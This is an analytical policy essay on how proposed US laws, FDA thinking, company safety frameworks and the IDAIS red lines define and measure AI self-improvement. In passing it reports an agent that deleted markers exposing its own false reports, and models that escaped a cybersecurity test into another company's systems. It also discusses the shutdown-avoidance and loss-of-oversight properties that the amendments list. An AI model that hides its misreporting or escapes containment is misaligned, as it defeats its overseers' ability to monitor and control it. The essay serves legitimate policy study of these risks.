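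The FDA is now considering similar problems in medical devices built on generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes as a basis for dialogue, not draft guidance. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper notes that such devices may change through their prompts, guardrails and orchestration logic as well as the underlying model. Most of these components are part of the agent code. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold and rely more on monitoring afterwards, and is taking comments until October 19, 2026.

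Monitoring works fairly well for medical devices, because a hospital can stop using a faulty program and go back to the previous version. Monitoring would give much less protection against a model that had already trained its successor, especially if the developer had published the successor's weights.

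## The Latta and Sherman amendments on autonomous improvement

The FDA and the EU classify changes to a system largely by whether its maker planned them. In June 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives proposed amendments that explicitly mention AI improvement. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, included it among the dangers that AI companies could cooperate to prevent. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, listed "recursively self-improving AI" as a sign of ambition in a machine.

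### The defense bill

Latta and Sherman both wanted to amend H.R. 8800, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Congress passes this act every year to authorize military programs, and members try to attach proposals on many other subjects. Both amendments would change the text in the House Rules Committee's *Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), which contains the bill as the Armed Services Committee approved it.

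The House never voted on either amendment because the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House can vote on, did not clear them for debate. The committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists Latta's amendment, cosponsored by the California Democrat George Whitesides, as number 581 and Sherman's as number 1048. It marks both "Submitted", whereas it marks the amendments cleared for debate "Made in Order". The House rejected the committee's first terms for debate on June 30, by 198 votes to 224, and accepted a second version on July 21, by 214 to 211. That version let members offer only the amendments the committee had cleared. The House then passed the bill. GovInfo's *H.R. 8800 (EH)* (2026), the record of the House text, gives July 22 as the date of the last action.

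### The exemption in Latta's amendment

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to hold back products. Two AI companies that agreed to delay a dangerous model could therefore face a lawsuit, even if their concern about the danger was sincere. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from these laws. Companies could share information or assistance, such as software, data or staff, to deal with a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI to reduce such a risk. Before doing so, they would have to give the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) written notice of the specific risk and the proposed restriction.

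The definition of a covered risk determines what companies may cooperate on. It lists six things that AI might have the potential to do, at any stage from development to release. The first three are harms:

- (A) give substantial help to anyone making or using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- (B) disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause a loss of control over it, in a way reasonably likely to have a significant impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety;
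- (C) substantially reduce the ability of the people or authorities responsible for an AI system to oversee, control or shut it down.

Under paragraph (D), AI poses a covered risk if it has the potential to "autonomously improve, or substantially facilitate the autonomous improvement of the capabilities of artificial intelligence" and that improvement creates "a reasonable risk" of one of the three harms. The last two paragraphs cover foreign adversaries and stolen or compromised models.

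### Paragraph (D) element by element

The amendment does not define "autonomously". The word could mean that no person reviews each change, that no person reviews the result, or that the system chooses its own goals. The amendment also leaves unclear whether "autonomously improve" refers to an AI system that improves itself or to one that improves AI in general.

"Substantially facilitate" extends the paragraph to AI that contributes to another system's improvement, for example by writing its training data. The word "substantially" excludes minor contributions, but the amendment sets no threshold. A company could not tell from the text whether AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving in Gemini's training time would qualify.

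The phrase "capabilities of artificial intelligence" includes a model that trains a more capable successor, so it avoids the problem with "its own". It probably also covers improvements to agent code, since people generally describe an agent as AI. It does not clearly cover a change that only makes training faster, or one that leaves ability unchanged.

"Reasonable risk" is an odd phrase, because people often call a risk reasonable when they consider it acceptable. Latta presumably meant a realistic risk. The paragraph on stolen models requires a "substantial risk", and courts usually assume that different words in the same law have different meanings. A reasonable risk is therefore probably smaller than a substantial one.

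The paragraph also combines several uncertain events. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance that its agent will improve itself autonomously. If the agent does, there is a 10 percent chance that it will disrupt a power grid, and a 50 percent chance that a disruption would seriously affect public safety. The chance of serious harm is then 0.5 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5). That would be a good reason for two companies to talk, but the amendment sets no threshold for whether it is enough.

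The risk condition could also be read as applying only to facilitating improvement, because courts often attach a limiting phrase to the words just before it. Any AI that might "autonomously improve" would then be a covered risk, even if it were harmless. A court would probably reject this reading because the paragraph is part of a definition of security risks. A drafter could remove the doubt by putting the risk condition first.

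Paragraph (D) adds to the three harms because it applies earlier. A model may provide no useful information about biological weapons but be able to train a successor that does. Companies could cooperate on the first model under paragraph (D) without having to argue that it would itself facilitate a weapon.

### Three programs under paragraph (D)

An engineer's overnight search for better training settings improves the capabilities of AI, and nobody reviews the individual trials. If the model classifies photographs, the search creates no reasonable risk of any listed harm, but it could if the model wrote attack software. The improver must also be AI itself. Latta uses the definition of AI from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and a script that only tries 64 combinations in turn probably would not meet it.

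AlphaEvolve is AI by any ordinary standard, since a Gemini model proposes the changes. Its best-known contribution to Gemini was a rule for dividing up calculations, which made training faster but could not change their results. It is hard to see how this rule created a risk of weapons or a loss of oversight. The 1 percent reduction in training time would only weakly support an argument from Google that faster training brings dangerous models sooner.

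The Darwin Gödel Machine improved an agent's programming ability without human review of each edit. Zhang and colleagues ran it in a sandbox and reported no harmful behavior in the main experiments, so the risk was probably too small to qualify. A similar search with a much stronger model could pose enough risk, because programming skill also helps people write cyber weapons.

The agent that deleted the markers exposing its false reports is harder to classify. The deletion made it harder for developers to monitor the agent, which is close to the harm in paragraph (C). But the developers could still read the edit, so a company might dispute that their ability to monitor the agent was reduced "substantially". Paragraph (C) would probably be a better basis for an exemption than paragraph (D), because it doesn't require the agent to have improved.

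| Program | Does it improve AI capabilities? | Does it make changes without human review of each? | Does it create a reasonable risk of a listed harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings search for a photograph classifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same search for a model that writes attack software | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| AlphaEvolve's rule for Gemini | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, main experiments | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
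| The agent that deleted the markers | Doubtful | Yes | Possibly, through loss of oversight |

The risk element is nearly all that separates these cases, including the classifier and the attack software. The word "autonomously" covers every program in the table if it means that nobody reviews each change, and it covers none if it means that the system chooses its own goals, since people chose what each program would optimize.

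A definition tied to harm avoids much of the technical difficulty of describing self-improvement, but it requires predicting harm. An investigator can establish from records which program changed which model, but experts will disagree about whether the change created a reasonable risk to a power grid, especially before anyone has tested the new version.

### The same words in an exemption and in a ban

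Suppose two companies each find that their agents can rewrite their own training scripts, and they agree to stop training for three months while they test better controls. Under Latta's amendment, a broad definition would make the antitrust exemption more likely to protect them. The amendment would not require them to stop training, and a third company could ignore their agreement. If the definition were too narrow to cover their case, the two companies would be subject to ordinary antitrust law and might decide not to discuss a real danger.

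A broad exemption has a cost, since companies could use safety as an excuse to limit competition. The amendment controls this mainly through other clauses:

- A company that relies on the exemption must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for a permitted purpose. "Exclusively" allows no more than an insubstantial part of the use to serve other purposes.
- A company that receives information must have reasonable internal controls on its use for anything else.
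- Information sharing does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information.
- The Attorney General or the FTC can ask a court to stop cooperation that is in bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive.

The list of forbidden practices applies to information sharing but not to agreed delays, presumably because these already limit what competitors offer. The advance notice is an additional protection for delays. These clauses allow the definition to be fairly loose.

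If Congress made it a crime to develop AI with the potential described in paragraph (D), the ban could reach an engineer tuning a model that finds software flaws so that her employer can repair its own network. The model could also help somebody build a cyber weapon. A broad reading of "reasonable risk" lets her employer warn a competitor about the model under the exemption, but under the ban it would expose her to prosecution for running an overnight search for better settings.

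The word "potential" would also cause more trouble in a criminal law. Companies need to be able to discuss a danger before it happens, so the exemption sensibly covers systems that have not yet improved anything. In a ban, the same word could make a developer guilty for what a system might have done. She would have to estimate this before training, while a prosecutor could judge it afterwards using the test results. A court might strike down such a law as too vague to follow.

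Companies would also argue for opposite readings of the same definition, emphasizing an agent's dangers in an antitrust case but calling it an ordinary programming tool in a criminal case. Under Latta's amendment, the government could use a company's notice of an agreed delay only to decide whether to seek a court order against the cooperation, and could not release it to the public. Without this limit, a frank notice might become evidence against the company if Congress later banned the same conduct.

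Vague wording can still do harm in an exemption. Courts generally read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and a company would learn whether its risk was "reasonable" only after it had shared the information and been sued. Cautious lawyers might advise against cooperating in the cases the amendment was meant to help. Congress could reduce this problem by letting companies rely on a written opinion from the FTC before they act.

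### Sherman's indicators of ambition

Sherman (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed to widen an existing definition, but his amendment identifies the defined term only by its location, page 1082, line 9 of the print. The Rules Committee's summary does not name the term either. The amendment moves a closing quotation mark, which suggests that the bill would insert the definition into another law.

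The term would "also" include an AI process that "may possess" any one of four things:

- (A) the capability to threaten continuity of government or the chain of command, or to cause a widespread loss of human oversight or control;
- (B) one or more "indicator properties" of self-awareness, such as the capacity to maintain and use an internal model of itself over time;
- (C) one or more indicator properties of ambition, including those of "misalignment, recursively self-improving AI, hacking, or verifiable deception to achieve uncontrollable goals";
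- (D) one or more indicator properties of avoiding shutdown, of preserving itself as a means to other goals, or of "instrumental goal presentation".

"Presentation" is probably a mistake for "preservation". The text is time-stamped 4:20 p.m. on June 18, 40 minutes before the deadline for amendments, so Sherman may have had little time to correct it.

Recursively self-improving AI is a kind of system, while the other items in paragraph (C) are faults or forms of behavior. The list could mean that recursive self-improvement indicates ambition, or that any sign of recursive self-improvement does, in which case an agent that merely edited its own code might qualify. The Sherman amendment defines neither recursive self-improvement nor ambition. Researchers use the first term in senses that range from one covering no deployed system to one covering a large part of current agent research.

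The connection between self-improvement and ambition is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents one objective, a higher score on programming tasks. Each successful agent could produce the next, but none gained a wider aim as a result. An AI system could also pursue dangerous goals without improving itself. A drafter who wants to regulate both would do better to define them separately.

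The words "may possess" broaden the paragraph further. They cover systems merely suspected of having a listed property, and a developer can rarely prove that a complex system lacks one. AutoGPT could overwrite its own source files if its user lifted the limit on where it can write. AlphaEvolve could run on a later Gemini model whose training it had made faster. An official could plausibly say that either program "may" be recursively self-improving. The newer BabyAGI might qualify under paragraph (B), because it keeps a lasting database of its own functions and checks it before writing new ones.

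Latta's amendment covers improvement only if it creates a risk of a listed harm. Sherman's joins its four paragraphs with "or", so a system can meet paragraph (C) without posing the serious danger described in paragraph (A). Requiring paragraph (A) together with one of the others would exclude most harmless programs. Replacing "may possess" with "has shown in testing" would also give developers something they could check, although it would exclude untested systems.

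The effect of this breadth depends on how the law uses the term. An overly broad definition would waste some researchers' time if the law only required the Pentagon to study the systems it covered, but it could exclude ordinary coding agents if the law barred the Pentagon from buying those systems. Sherman (2026) used similar language in a companion *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, number 934, where it would have done little harm. The amendment expressed the view that the government should work with AI companies on research to control systems' ability to develop "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" or goals of their own. It would have imposed no duty on anyone, so Congress could have adopted it without settling what ambition in a machine means. The Rules Committee did not clear it for a vote either.

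## The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act and measures of AI-run research

George Whitesides, the California Democrat who cosponsored Latta's amendment, tried a different approach two months later. In August 2026, he and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced H.R. 10180, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The bill would let the government find out how much of the work of building AI systems is done by other AI systems, without banning or exempting anything.

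The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) uses the words "self-improving" only in its title. Its operative phrase describes AI that can "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" an AI system. The word "an" means the phrase covers a model that trains its successor, which a definition limited to a system that improves "itself" would miss. The phrase does not require the research to succeed, the first system to improve, or the new system to carry out the next round of research. The bill therefore avoids most of the difficulties of defining recursive self-improvement.

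### The duties and who owes them

The bill would amend the law governing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Developers can sign agreements with NIST under which it tests their models before release. The bill would require the agency's director to do three things:

1. assess trends in what AI systems can do, including how far they can carry out AI research autonomously;
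2. sign a testing agreement with the developer of a frontier system only if the developer must disclose, on request, how far AI did or helped with the work of building that system;
3. include in each such evaluation a test of whether the system can itself do or help with AI research autonomously.

The director also decides which systems count as "frontier", so the bill needs no compute threshold. A wrong decision only affects who has to answer questions, so this much discretion is less of a concern than it would be in a criminal law.

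The bill requires nothing of developers until they sign an agreement. The Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan's *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) presents this as an advantage because participation is voluntary and companies face no new mandates. The bill also sets no penalty for careless or evasive answers. A company that did not want to disclose anything could refuse to sign, and the director could not then agree to test its model, which would leave the government knowing less than it does now.

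One of Whitesides' two reasons for the bill, given in his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, was a July incident that no federal agency had seen coming. In that incident, MeriTalk explains, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that develops AI tools. The bill would probably not have helped, because information about who wrote a model's training code does not show whether the model can break out of a test.

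His other reason, that the largest laboratories' most advanced systems are not always public, applies better to the bill. If a company uses an unreleased model to build the model it submits for testing, the director could ask about that, because the disclosure covers the use of any AI system. But a model that the company keeps for its own researchers and never submits would not itself undergo the test.

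### Three kinds of information

The bill gives three examples of what the director may request:

- a metric of AI use in development that the company already keeps "in the ordinary course of business";
- an estimate of how much of this use took place without human review;
- a description of the method behind the estimate.

Asking for an existing metric makes it harder for a company to prepare a flattering number for the government. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that companies could easily game mandatory risk reports, and points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. But a company that keeps no metric has nothing to report, and its lawyers might advise it not to start keeping one.

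The bill does not define "without human review". Suppose a coding agent makes 100 changes to a model's training code. An engineer reads 10 of them, automatic tests check the other 90, and a team examines the finished model before release. If review means reading each change before it takes effect, 90 percent of the work had no human review. If examining the finished model is enough, all of the work was reviewed. Chen and colleagues found that most current research is done this way, with people checking outcomes, so the estimate of work done without human review could be close to zero or close to 100 percent for the same laboratory, depending on the definition.

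A description of the method largely solves this problem. An official who knows that one company counted individual changes and another counted finished models can avoid comparing the two figures.

### AutoML and a coding assistant under the bill

The bill uses "autonomously" when describing the trends the director assesses and the capability the director tests, but not in the disclosure requirement. A developer would have to disclose any use of AI to "facilitate or conduct" the work, however small or closely supervised.

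The engineer who tunes a photograph classifier overnight has no obligations, because she is not developing a frontier system and has not signed anything. Even if she were tuning a frontier model, her 64-combination script would probably not count as AI. TPE is a closer case because it learns from earlier trials. A coding agent such as the one in Karpathy's autoresearch clearly counts as AI.

If people had reviewed only the 20 useful changes from the agent's 700 experiments, about 97 percent of the experiments but none of the adopted changes would have gone without human review. A good disclosure would give both figures. The bill does not specify a unit, so this again depends on the description of the method.

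Suppose an engineer at a large laboratory uses a coding assistant that suggests the rest of each line as she types. She reads every suggestion and rejects many. The assistant "facilitates" development on any ordinary reading, so the disclosure requirement covers its use, though none of that use would count as work without human review. The requirement would also cover AlphaEvolve's rule for training Gemini if Google submitted the resulting model. Google could report the 1 percent saving in training time, and nobody would have to decide whether that was enough to make Gemini self-improving.

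This broad wording places little burden on companies, because reporting a harmless search wastes only some staff time. If a ban used the same wording, a company would have to stop the search or risk prosecution.

A broad definition has some drawbacks even here. If AI helped with nearly every line of code at a laboratory, the share of work counted as "AI-assisted" would stay near 100 percent even as AI went from suggesting lines to running whole projects. Companies may also worry more about reporting commercially valuable information than about the paperwork, since the bill has no confidentiality clause and they would have to rely on existing trade secret protections.

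### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to measure this shift. The index grades the company's AI research and development by how much of the work its Claude models do. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. Anthropic reported that the share of work at that level rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August.

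The index is the kind of metric the bill would let the director request, but it would not measure human review. When Claude leads work under supervision, a person might read every change or only glance at the results once a week. The 26 percent could therefore be consistent with almost any estimate of unreviewed work.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People could not easily grade so much work by hand, but using models makes errors hard to spot. If Claude really leads 20 percent of the work, and the rating model wrongly rates one in ten of the remaining tasks as AL4, the index would be 28 percent (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10). Replacing the rating model could also change the index without any change in how people work. These problems are manageable if Anthropic uses the index to follow its own progress, but a law that attached duties to a threshold of, say, 50 percent would need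 human graders to check a random sample.

The index also measures how much of the research AI leads, which is different from how fast the research goes. A company could have AI lead half its research and move no faster, perhaps because people then spend their time checking the results.

### Thresholds for acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined roughly as a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. A test of this kind works for a single self-editing agent as well as for a laboratory full of people and models, because it measures the pace of improvement regardless of how the improvement came about. It requires a baseline, a way to measure progress and a decision about how long "sustained" is.

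METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how fast the company was improving its models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR examined data on released and unreleased models, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

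The estimate is close to the threshold but very uncertain. The table shows how much it depends on the method. The first two rows come from thezvi's and Infobae's reports on system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about new models.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's own benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
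| METR, adding models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| METR, across different ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

If a statute imposed duties at a twofold acceleration, a prosecutor and a defendant could both find support in this table. The baseline is also open to dispute. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on the messier work that people care about.

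METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. If Anthropic now moves at 1.9 times its old pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. A statute would have to specify whether its threshold applied to all of the acceleration or only to the part that AI caused, which is much harder to prove.

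Staff estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI makes half of a research project 12 times faster and leaves the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, unchanged, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

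In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, because a survey of how staff used the model had problems with sample size, question design and framing. The bill's request for a method would let a federal official criticize a survey in the same way, but the bill gives nobody the power to demand a better one.

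There is also disagreement about whether Anthropic has already crossed its thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it "plausible" that they had crossed an early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. After she read the acceleration study, it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

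Outsiders cannot settle the matter from published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A statutory test would therefore need an official with a right to see the evidence, as the FDA has when it reviews a medical device. The bill would provide a limited version of this right for companies that sign agreements.

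The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical, defined as fully automated AI research, if it can work as an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or if for several months it produces improvements as large as a whole model generation in a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

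The fivefold test is the most useful of these to a drafter because someone could check it against dates. But companies decide what to call a generation, and OpenAI could in principle release smaller ones. The High threshold is much harder to prove because it compares a model with a hypothetical employee.

The two companies' thresholds would also classify the same facts differently. A doubling of pace counts as dramatic under Anthropic's policy but falls well short of OpenAI's fivefold test. If a legislator wrote "recursive self-improvement, as the developer's safety framework defines it", the two companies would be subject to different laws, and each could change the law that applied to it by revising its framework.

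### Amodei's proposed speed limit

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule that depends less on measuring acceleration. His outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles. The main idea is a waiting period, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

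Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the rule would apply to companies at or near the frontier, and only when a new model is significantly more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment, and Amodei has said the wait could grow.

A waiting period appeals to drafters because nobody has to prove that a system improved itself, or that a person failed to approve a change. An investigator needs to know when training ended, when the wait ended and what the company did with the model in between. Almost all of the difficulty is in the third question, because the answer depends on what "used to develop" means.

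Some uses are easy to classify. If the new model writes training code for its successor, the company has used it to develop the successor. If it answers customers' questions about invoices, the company has not. Several common uses lie in between:

- **Training data.** The new model writes a million worked examples, and the company trains the next model on them. This surely counts as developing a successor. But Anthropic's own rule covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", and a company could call data production manufacturing and not research.
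- **Infrastructure.** The new model improves the assignment of jobs in a data center, as AlphaEvolve did at Google. The next model trains on the computing capacity this frees, though that may not have been the aim.
- **Testing.** The company spends the waiting period testing the new model, and engineers learn from its failures how to build a better one. A ban on this would defeat the purpose of waiting.
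- **Safety work.** Anthropic's rule lets the new model work on safety and security. Research that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, so much of it is capability research too.

The safety exemption has drawn the sharpest criticism. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities work and safety work. A rule based on what research is "aimed at" requires proof of purpose, and a team can sincerely aim at both capabilities and safety.

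A statute could instead restrict access by forbidding a company to connect a new model to the code, data and computers it uses to train other models until the wait is over, except for safety projects on a list the company files beforehand. Records of which program called which model would then provide most of the proof. The rule would also delay some harmless work, such as fixing a spelling mistake in the training code, but waiting two or three months would do that work very little harm. The infrastructure case would still need its own rule, because a job scheduler serves every project in the data center.

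Someone would have to check the records. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI companies, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. But thezvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A statute that relied on these evaluators would need to specify which logs they could see.

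Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training, so the rule as worded does not cover a partly trained model that writes data for a successor. A company that trains its models continuously could also dispute when training ended. Because the rule covers only significantly more capable models, a company could make many small improvements and never trigger the wait. The EU's threshold for modified models has the same weakness. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period would largely fix this.

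### What a wait would achieve

Amodei argued in his first essay on pacing, in September, that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Critics doubt that the waiting period would delay AI by that much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate a takeoff from dangerously capable AI. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly a year to a year and a half.

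Even that overstates the delay, because the company continues its research with its previous model during the wait. Suppose research is 1.8 times as fast with the old model as with people working alone, and would be twice as fast with the new one. In 60 days with the old model, the company does what would have taken 54 days with the new one (60 × 1.8 / 2), so the wait delays its research by six days.

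Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a detailed forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They estimated that 60-day waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in total, and 14-day waits by 37 days. These figures are only as reliable as the model, which has to assume how quickly AI will speed up research, but the basic argument holds under many assumptions.

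The same arithmetic partly supports Amodei's control rod analogy. If the old model doubled the speed of research and the new one would quadruple it, a 60-day wait would delay research by 30 days instead of six. The limit has more effect when each model is much better than the last, which is when a runaway loop would be most dangerous. It has little effect on the steady acceleration that METR measured.

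Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, made this second point in comments that Common Dreams (2026) reported. He said nothing in the outline would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would continue as before "with a stamp of approval".

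Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the think tank LawAI, agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would support a law based on it. He said the only federal bill the company had backed did none of what Amodei now proposed. He suggested writing the strong bill the essay describes and then asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

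## Proposed bans on self-improvement without human approval

Amodei's waiting period would slow the use of AI to build better AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, wants to prohibit self-improving AI until the government has safeguards in place. In September 2026 he announced a bill to do this, the Human Control Over AI Act, and gave CNBC a summary. Stan (2026) covered the plan for The Next Web in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, but the publication had not seen the bill. The wording therefore comes from press reports, which differ on a point that determines what the ban would cover.

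### The reported wording

Common Dreams described the bill's target as AI "capable of improving itself and modifying its objectives without human input". Stan described it as a model that either recursively self-improves or independently alters its core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Either report may be a loose paraphrase, and the bill may define some of these terms.

The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, with a focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, and so would those who knowingly deploy an unauthorized system.

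The bill had little chance in the Congress of 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson hoped that any safeguards would be "voluntary", and President Trump expected the companies to police each other. Democrats take over the House in January 2027 (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Khanna would have to reintroduce his in the new Congress. In December he also asked for "a global pause on RSI" in a treaty with China (IANS, *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*, 2026). He explained RSI as recursive self-improvement, "or self-improving AI", treating the two terms as equivalent.

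### "And" or "or"

If the law uses "and", a prosecutor would normally have to prove both that a system improves itself and that it modifies its objectives. The Darwin Gödel Machine does only the first. Its agents rewrote their own code and got better at programming, but people had fixed the objective in a search program that the agents could not edit. The original BabyAGI comes closer to doing only the second. It writes and reorders its own list of tasks, which a prosecutor might call objectives, but nobody has shown that it gets better at anything. The "and" version would therefore cover neither program, while the "or" version might cover both. Even then, the word "core" in Stan's account would probably exclude BabyAGI, because its overall objective comes from the user.

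Courts sometimes depart from the ordinary reading of "and". In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court interpreted a law that offers shorter sentences to a defendant who "does not have" three features of a criminal record, listed with "and". The majority held that any one of the three disqualifies a defendant, which gave "and" the effect of "or". Khanna's ban would describe what a system does, not what it lacks, so the ordinary reading is more likely. Courts also tend to resolve serious doubt about what a criminal law means in the defendant's favor.

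The position of "without human input" also affects what the ban covers. If the phrase applies only to modifying objectives, the "or" version would ban a system that improves itself even when an engineer approves every change. If it applies to both self-improvement and modifying objectives, a defendant could argue that every existing program runs on some human input. For example, Zhang and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine its goal, tests and budget. "Approval" is a stricter requirement than "input" because a person must decide on the change.

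Khanna has described the target differently on other occasions. On September 12 he spoke of AI that can "improve itself and exceed human capability", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Two weeks later he called it "AI that can train itself" in an interview reported in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Speeches and interviews aren't expected to be as precise as statutes, but each phrase would produce a different law.

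| Wording | Darwin Gödel Machine | SEAL | A model that trains its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves itself and modifies its objectives (Common Dreams) | No | No | Doubtful |
| Recursively self-improves, or changes its own objectives or controls (Stan) | Probably | Possibly | Doubtful |
| Improves itself and exceeds human capability (The Tribune) | No | No | Doubtful |
| Can train itself (IANS) | No | Yes | Doubtful |

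SEAL, the model that writes its own training examples, fits the last wording well, but the Darwin Gödel Machine does not, because it trains nothing. Every entry in the last column is doubtful because the wordings all refer to a system that changes or trains itself, and a successor is a separate system. Khanna surely means to include successors, and the bill could do so with one extra sentence. An earlier proposal shows how.

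### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of talks between Chinese and Western experts, held its second meeting in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. Twenty-four people signed the resulting statement, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

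IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines for AI. Under the first, an AI system must not be able to replicate or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so a model that trains its equal or superior without that approval and assistance crosses the line even if its own weights and code stay the same.

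That sentence also excludes some harmless cases. In Karpathy's autoresearch, a coding agent improves a language model far weaker than the agent's own, so the result is not a system of similar ability. Zoph and Le's architecture search is less clear. The networks it produced could recognize photographs, which the controller that designed them could not do. They were more capable in that one respect, so a statute would have to specify which abilities count.

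"Approval and assistance" is a stricter condition than approval alone. If an engineer had read and approved every edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine, she would have given explicit approval, but the agents would still have done all the work. If assistance means contributing to the improvement, the system would violate the ban despite her review. If it only means providing computers and electricity, every system today meets the condition.

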